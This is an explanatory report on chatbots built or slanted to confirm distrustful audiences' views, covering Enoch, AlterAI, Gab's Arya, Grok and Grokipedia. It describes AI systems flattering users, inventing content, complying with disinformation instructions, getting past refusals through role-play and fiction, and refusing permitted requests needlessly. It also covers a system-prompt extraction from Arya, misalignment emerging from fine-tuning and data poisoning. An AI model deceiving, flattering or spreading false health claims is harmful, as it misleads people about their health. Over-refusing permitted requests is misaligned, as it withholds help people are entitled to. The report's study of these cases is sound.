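Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, "woke" company in a dispute that had little to do with a chatbot's answers. 商傳媒 reports that he did so after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and that he temporarily ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security.

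None of these rules governs what a chatbot tells a parent at home, though a company might find it simpler to sell the same model to everyone. They could matter more if a health agency bought a chatbot to answer the public's questions. An official who relied on the CDC's rewritten page could fail a model for saying flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, because it had not acknowledged uncertainty. Another official could rely on the studies and fail a model for saying that the question was open. The order requires accuracy but does not specify who decides which information is reliable.

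## Chatbots built to agree with distrustful audiences

Some critics of mainstream AI assistants have built their own. In July 2025, Mike Adams, who runs the alternative-medicine website Natural News, launched Enoch, a chatbot he described as the only AI engine in the world "trained on reality". His media company, Brighteon, posted sample answers on Telegram, including one to a prompt asking Enoch to explain in detail "why climate change is a junk science hoax". The answer affirmed the premise and gave nine reasons, one of which was that the people behind the hoax want to reduce the world's population.

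Enoch is a belief-confirming chatbot, meaning its maker has instructed it, trained it or given it documents so that it supports a community's views. Other kinds of chatbot might have given the same answer for different reasons.

### Whose side the chatbot takes

If a vaccine opponent and a paediatrician each tell a sycophantic chatbot what they believe and ask whether they are right, it tends to agree with both. A belief-confirming chatbot agrees with the vaccine opponent and argues with the paediatrician. An unfiltered chatbot, whose maker has removed the usual refusals but hasn't built it to favour either side, will write either person's case on request.

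A neutral question is a better test of these chatbots than a loaded request like the one about climate change, which can't tell them apart because any of them might go along with it. The maker's label isn't conclusive either. Uncensored AI's name implies only an absence of filters, but when Euronews (2026) tried it, one of its answers began "Wake up, sheep" and called the European Union a dictatorship. A model that had only lost its filters would be more likely to describe the EU's institutions, so unless the reporters asked for a rant, somebody has probably instructed this one to talk that way.

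A chatbot's developers can also build in a viewpoint and disclose it. Magisterium AI, for example, tells users that it bases its answers on Catholic Church documents. Disclosure lets users know whose view they are getting and look elsewhere for another, though it doesn't make an answer true.

### Three ways to change the answers

The quickest method is to write a system prompt, which gives the model instructions without changing what it has learned. The model may refuse the instructions, gradually stop following them in a long conversation or, as happened with Grok, take them much further than the operator wanted.

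Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which alters its internal numbers, so the change remains even without a system prompt or an internet connection. Its effects are harder to predict. The model may adopt the new view on subjects the examples covered but keep the old one on others, and its behavior can also change in unexpected ways on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began praising Nazis and giving malicious advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

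A maker can instead leave the model unchanged and control which sources it retrieves before answering. Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a test of the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network. When asked how to deal with media bias, the chatbot sensibly advised reading outlets from across the political spectrum. Of the five sources it cited for this advice, four were Fox News articles and the fifth was a report from Kennedy's health department.

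A chosen library of documents can make a chatbot favour one side without any instruction to do so. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) reports a study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. Models repeated false medical claims that the researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. The method is less effective when the library has nothing relevant, because the model then falls back on its training. It is also the easiest of the three methods to detect, as long as the chatbot lists its sources.

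### How easily the models comply

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether companies' safeguards would stop an operator from turning a model into a source of false health information. The system prompt called for a formal, scientific tone, and each model answered ten questions twice. In this study, which Malone cited, 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. The false claims included that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that 5G causes infertility.

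Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused any requests, and 8 of its 20 answers were still false. With so few answers, its true rate of false answers could be from about 20% to 60%, but its difference from the other models is too large to be due to chance. Radio Free's *How Often Do AIs Lie and Censor* (2025), a copy of Robert Malone's article, describes Claude as "consistently refusing", which is too generous because it complied 40% of the time.

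In November 2025, Modi and colleagues, members of the same group, tested consumer chatbots, this time with no hidden instructions. They made 30 direct requests for disinformation and disguised another 60, half as role-play and half as requests for fiction.

| Company | 2025 study, false answers under a hidden instruction | November 2025, direct requests that worked | November 2025, disguised requests that worked |
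|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Anthropic | 8 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Google | 20 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Meta | 20 of 20 | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| xAI (Grok) | 20 of 20 | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not tested | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |

OpenAI's much better result in the later study may be due to the newer model, to the request coming from a user instead of an operator, or to both. GPT-5.2's refusal to argue for conspiracy theories suggests that OpenAI's newer models resist such requests from operators too. But a good model isn't enough to prevent disinformation. Microsoft's Copilot ran on GPT-5, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT, and still wrote disinformation for nearly half of the direct requests.

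In both studies, the researchers asked for information they knew to be false, whereas Adams presumably believes he is making his chatbot tell the truth. An instruction to distrust drug companies and health agencies contains no request to lie, so a safeguard designed to detect such requests might miss it, even if the answers were the same.

### Enoch and Neo-LLM

Adams announced his project in late 2023. David Gorski's Respectful Insolence post *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) quotes Adams's plan for a free chatbot that people could download and use offline. Adams intended to build it on open-source systems, using millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors, and promised it by the end of March 2024. Gorski wondered whether it would be a real language model or old search software under a new name.

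In June 2025, the Australian news site Crikey reported on Neo-LLM, a chatbot trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. News reports disagree about who made it. Tangermann's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* relays Crikey's report and credits a Texan anti-vaxxer, while Greece Fact Check credits supporters of Mike Adams, the founder of Natural News. Adams is himself a Texan opponent of vaccines, and his company gave the name Neo to the models it released in 2024, which Enoch succeeded. The dates fit, because Adams said at Enoch's launch that it had taken about 20 months, which would mean work began around the time of his first announcement.

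If the Natural News articles average 800 words, 100,000 of them total 80 million words. That is plenty to fine-tune an existing model but far too little to train a large one from scratch, which takes trillions of words. Adams has since described a much bigger collection, including more than 10,000 books on alternative medicine and self-reliance. With either collection, the underlying model had probably already learned a good deal of ordinary medicine from the web.

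Adams put the cost at less than $2 million. The model is small by current standards, with 12 billion internal numbers, and Brighteon says it runs on phones and laptops at five or six tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which is about as fast as most people read. A model that runs offline gives its owner privacy, and no company or government can switch it off, but nobody can correct it remotely either.

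One prompt in the launch samples was about how the deep state "under Joe Biden" had tried to destroy General Michael Flynn. Enoch accepted this false premise and listed seven tactics, including Flynn's forced resignation and his prosecution for lying to the FBI. Flynn resigned and was charged in 2017, when Trump was president, and Trump pardoned him before Biden took office. In another answer, Enoch wrongly stated that a judge had cut Roger Stone's prison sentence to 40 days of home confinement because of the pandemic, when Trump had commuted the sentence. Enoch's audience would have liked the true version better, so this mistake looks more like a small model's weakness than slant.

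The climate answer also combines two contradictory claims, that temperatures have not risen in two decades and that increased solar activity explains the recent warming. Adams nevertheless announced that Enoch "beats ChatGPT and Grok", in a broadcast that Brighteon (2025) advertised as including a segment on "Reality-Based Scoring". A test that uses Adams's views as the standard for accuracy will favour a model he trained. An outsider would learn more by asking Enoch neutral questions and checking the answers against the evidence.

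In October 2025, Brighteon (2025) announced Enoch 2.0, which has "coaches" for wellness and personal finance. Brighteon's *We've just launched our newest AI engine at BrightU.ai* promoted a further release on a channel where Adams also recommends a gold and silver dealer. He promised another model for early 2026. The chatbot is free and has no ads, but Adams sells supplements and survival gear, so he can profit if it sends people towards the remedies and precautions he recommends. The number of users is unknown. Tangermann could report only that Neo-LLM's promotional videos had drawn tens of thousands of views.

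### AlterAI and Gab

AlterAI's developers make similar promises. TheJoAI's *AlterAi*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, says that the chatbot is "designed to tell the truth first", that it takes no money from big companies and that its team is small. The entry gives the chatbot's launch date as June 2026, but people were already using it in December 2025, including Steve Kirsch, who had an earlier vaccine chatbot of his own.

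The most useful outside test came from Jeff Duntemann, a writer on computing and science fiction who found AlterAI through Malone's newsletter. He recounts in *Testing alter.systems* that he began with a neutral question, "Who is Jeff Duntemann?" The reply was largely accurate about his career but praised him as an independent thinker who values "personal mastery over institutional dependence". He then asked about his fiction and accepted each offer to go deeper. Within a few turns, AlterAI said his stories about alien machines were really about drug companies hiding clinical data and journals enforcing dogma, though he had mentioned neither subject.

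This suggests that the chatbot had a built-in viewpoint and wasn't merely sycophantic, because he had given it no sign that he held these opinions. It also flattered him a lot. He subscribed after thinking, "This thing is buttering me up so I'll subscribe."

A month later, in *More Testing of alter.systems*, Duntemann described asking AlterAI what his novel *The Everything Machine* was about. Without citing a source, AlterAI invented a thriller in which governments and corporations try to suppress a machine that can make anything. Grok correctly answered that the novel is about colonists stranded near an alien planet, and cited Duntemann's blog. A chatbot that tends to invent stories like this might be just as likely to fill a gap in the evidence about a vaccine with a story of suppression.

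AlterAI also gave him some good advice. When he asked about a weight-loss supplement from a spam email, it replied that nobody had shown the product to work and that the glowing reviews were suspicious. It refused to print the lyrics of "Land of Hope and Glory" on copyright grounds, although the 1902 lyrics are out of copyright. Such needless caution is typical of mainstream assistants, and may be left over from a model built by someone else.

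When Gorski asked AlterAI a plain question about vaccines and autism, it endorsed a link between them. That answer is still the best reason to call it belief-confirming. AlterAI also readily offers explanations it can't support. In *Query about Steve Kirsch and Chatbots, from AlterAI*, the user asks how it knows about Kirsch's methods, and the reply refers to "public self-documentation" without linking to any posts.

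Gab, a social network popular with the far right, shows how a system prompt can hide a viewpoint. In early 2024 it released dozens of chatbots, including imitations of Hitler and Trump. Users soon got its general-purpose chatbot, Arya, to print its instructions. Gab had told it to be unbiased and impartial, but also to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that vaccines are bad. A user who hadn't seen the instructions would have taken these claims for impartial findings. Some of Gab's AI also worked poorly. Duntemann recalls that Gabby, which he had tried earlier, described every woman he asked about as an opera singer in Germany who specialised in Verdi.

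### Grok

Grok is harder to classify. Its maker, xAI, sells it to the general public, and it writes code and answers homework questions like its rivals. But Elon Musk promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots and has repeatedly tried to move its answers to the right.

Musk's best-known attempt went wrong within days. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the weekend after 4 July, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". On Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, after a video-game character, and making antisemitic remarks about a stranger's surname. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with Jews, it named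 Hitler. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, was delighted by Grok's behaviour.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, attributes the posts to Grok's new instructions and the material it learned from. xAI instead said that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that the old instructions led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

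The timing supports xAI's explanation. Grok had been running on the weekend's instructions for at least a day before its worst posts, and the 16 hours ended on the Tuesday afternoon, when it stopped replying in text. But the old instructions also encouraged political incorrectness, so the two explanations overlap. If xAI is right, sycophancy was a major cause of the posts. Musk complained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and neo-Nazi accounts had been goading it.

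The request for political incorrectness probably produced praise of Hitler because a model learns which opinions and styles of speech go together. On the web, people who boast of being politically incorrect and dismiss the media sometimes also make antisemitic remarks, so a model told to adopt one of these habits can pick up the others. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

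Without such instructions, Grok often disappoints the people it was supposed to please. It has described Musk's gestures at an event for Trump's inauguration as fascism. In November 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported another reply that criticised its owner. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI. Grok Still Sided With Fact-Checkers* summarises an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, who treats this record as evidence that chatbots are hard to pull away from expert opinion.

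Grok's own explanation, in a reply to a user reported by Futurism, was that xAI had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". This is weak evidence, because a model has no reliable access to its own training and Grok may have picked up the story from posts on X. A better explanation is that xAI needs Grok to be accurate about most things in order to sell it. Accuracy about history, medicine and statistics depends largely on mainstream text, much of which contradicts Musk's supporters. Adams has less need for Enoch to be accurate about most things, because few people would choose it for general tasks such as preparing a tax return.

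Grok also has a semi-official role. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reports that the health department's website realfood.gov invites the public to "get real answers about real food" and passes their questions to Grok. The reporters found that Grok would answer almost anything, but they did not show that it had adopted Kennedy's views on nutrition.

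### Grokipedia

In 2025, after Grok's reply about right-wing violence, Musk promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and remove the errors. That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, though many of its first articles were copied from Wikipedia. If models' answers keep contradicting their owner because of the text they draw on, changing that text is a logical next step. Models that the owner doesn't control can also draw on an encyclopedia.

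Wikipedia lets anyone see every change to an article and who made it. PolitiFact reports that Grokipedia's registered users can suggest corrections, but readers can't see what has changed. It is also unclear whether a person or Grok decides whether to accept the corrections. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and so is not a neutral judge, criticises Grokipedia's "limited transparency and oversight". People who turn to Grokipedia because they think anonymous editors control Wikipedia are therefore less able to check who changed an article and how.

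### How the danger might grow

Gorski feared in 2023 that Adams would be the first of many, and that specialised chatbots would make misinformation much worse. This worry combines the claims that the chatbots are cheap to make, that they persuade people, that people choose them over mainstream assistants, that they then displace better sources, and that their output ends up in the search results and training text on which other chatbots depend. If people don't choose them, their persuasiveness matters much less.

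The claim that these chatbots are easy to make has the most support. Modi and colleagues needed only about a paragraph of instructions to make chatbots give false health answers, and showed that a chatbot in OpenAI's public GPT Store could give similar ones. Crikey also found a customised bot built to talk parents out of vaccinating their children. Ashley Hopkins, the senior researcher on the 2025 study, says in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) that "malicious actors will inevitably attempt to exploit" such weaknesses. People who sincerely believe their chatbots' answers will try to exploit them too.

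Finding an audience is harder than building a chatbot, and low cost was not enough to attract one for two of Adams's other projects. He told his listeners in 2023 that his earlier website linking nutrients to diseases had attracted little attention and that his natural health search engine had struggled to grow.

Experiments provide good evidence that large AI models can persuade undecided people of conspiracy theories by arguing with them, but nobody has measured the effect of Enoch, AlterAI or Arya. Enoch is much smaller than the models in those experiments. Its errors might put off a doubtful reader, although most readers would not notice one such error, naming the wrong sitting president. Most of Enoch's users also already agree with it, so it is more likely to make their existing attitudes more extreme and more certain, as validating chatbots did in a study by Rathje and colleagues.

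### Whether people choose an AI that agrees with them

The best evidence on how people choose between chatbots comes from X, where Republicans were more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks and Democrats to ask Perplexity. *@Grok Is This True?* treats this as a sign of polarised attitudes to particular models. But both chatbots rated Republican posts inaccurate more often, so these users weren't choosing a chatbot that would agree with them, at least not successfully. They may have been choosing a brand or an owner they liked.

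By contrast, the QAnon board that preferred ChatGPT's explanation of Flynn's remarks to Grok's ignored the brand and took the answer its members wanted. If distrustful people choose answers this way, they have less need for a special chatbot, because asking an ordinary one a leading question will often get them the answer they want.

Experiments on related questions give mixed results. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues preferred a chatbot that validated their political views, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic assistant less than the ordinary one. In 2024, Nikhil Sharma and colleagues published an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot that expressed opinions. When the chatbot agreed with them, their questions became more one-sided. None of these studies gave people who distrust science a choice between a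 mainstream assistant and one built for them.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give vaccine doubters free access to both kinds of chatbot for a month and record which one they opened for each question. Some participants would see the chatbots' real names and makers, and others only the labels A and B. If doubters preferred the belief-confirming chatbot only when they knew its name, loyalty would explain the choice, whereas the content would explain a preference that appeared even with the plain labels. Doubters might also use it for vaccine questions and go back to ChatGPT for everything else, which would limit what else they could learn from it.

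Recommendations may matter more than any of this. Distrustful communities already have people who suggest what to read, and those people can also recommend a chatbot. Duntemann tried AlterAI because Malone had praised it, and Kirsch publishes AlterAI's replies to a large following.

### What the chatbots replace

There is some evidence that AI can displace other ways of checking facts. X's Community Notes let volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how much people would have participated in Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, the numbers of requests, notes, ratings and contributors all fell below those estimates. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports that volunteers proposed far fewer notes after Grok's arrival, and the Renault team suggests that chatbots may be a substitute for the notes. Neither finding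 proves that Grok caused the decline, because other things on X were changing too, and Zhou and Hou's estimates rely on a trend from only three months of earlier data.

Grok is used widely enough to make this kind of displacement plausible. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of X users ask Grok for a fact-check every day, although it has confidently spread false claims about breaking news such as the Bondi Beach attack.

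The harm from Enoch, a chatbot made from Natural News content, depends on what its users would otherwise have read. A woman who asks Enoch about a lump in her breast instead of asking ChatGPT may miss advice that could save her life. If she would have searched Natural News anyway, Enoch changes little, and it might even help slightly where it retains the underlying model's general medical knowledge. Nobody has published figures on which kind of user is more common.

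### Output that returns to the web

Chatbots' answers reach the web. Kirsch posts them, other supporters put whole transcripts online, and Adams offered Enoch to alternative journalists as a tool for researching, editing and promoting their stories. It is less clear whether this changes what mainstream assistants tell people.

Enoch's claims could spread by entering other models' training data. According to NYU Langone, a January 2025 paper by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team reported that replacing 0.001% of a medical model's training text with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful answers. But the team deliberately put the false text directly into the data, whereas a company that filters its training text might remove much of such text. The web also already contains decades of claims like Enoch's, so the chatbot adds more repetition than new ideas.

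The other way is through search, which works faster. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. In NPR's test in August 2026, chatbots debunked most of the false stories they were asked about. Huo reports that the researchers wrote 30 questions about false stories that had first appeared within the previous nine months, at a time when at least one pro-Kremlin site was using AI to publish even more. The two tests used different questions, so they can't show how much the chatbots improved, but the later one shows that flooding the web with false stories doesn't guarantee that chatbots will repeat them.

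An encyclopedia may find its way into chatbots' answers more easily than a propaganda site. In January 2026, The Guardian found that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as Iranian organisations, but not when reporters asked it to repeat well-known falsehoods. Obscure subjects have fewer competing sources, so errors about them are more likely to reach the answer and harder for users to notice. The Guardian's result shows that one AI's writing can become another's source, but not that this has happened with the output of belief-confirming chatbots.

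### The case for many kinds of chatbot

There is still a case for having alternatives to the few most popular assistants. If a handful of companies answer most of the world's questions, a mistake they share reaches nearly everyone. For example, a chatbot whose makers distrusted the mainstream text of 2020 might have treated the origin of COVID-19 as an open question. Governments can also pressure companies, as Trump's order on "woke AI" shows, and people of any politics might want an assistant that no official can alter. Adams's offline model has this advantage, whatever one thinks of its contents.

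Competition between chatbots also helps users check answers. Malone learned something real by asking Grok and ChatGPT the same question. Duntemann knew at once that AlterAI had made up a plot for his novel, but someone who hadn't read the book could have become suspicious by comparing AlterAI's description with Grok's. People disagree about values as well as facts. A religious family may reasonably want an assistant that answers questions about marriage or death from within the family's own tradition, and such questions may have no neutral answer.

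The argument is weaker for questions that evidence can settle. A Catholic or socialist chatbot adds a perspective, but one that tells parents vaccines cause autism gives them a false answer, and their child bears the risk. Having several chatbots also doesn't correct such errors if each community consults only its own.

Supporters of plural models could still ask makers to state a chatbot's viewpoint, publish its instructions and have it cite sources that readers can open, whichever side it takes. Makers who accuse mainstream companies of hiding their biases have particular reason to disclose their own. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt after an earlier incident in May 2025, which let outsiders connect the July posts to a change in the prompt's wording. Gab's instructions became public only because users extracted them.
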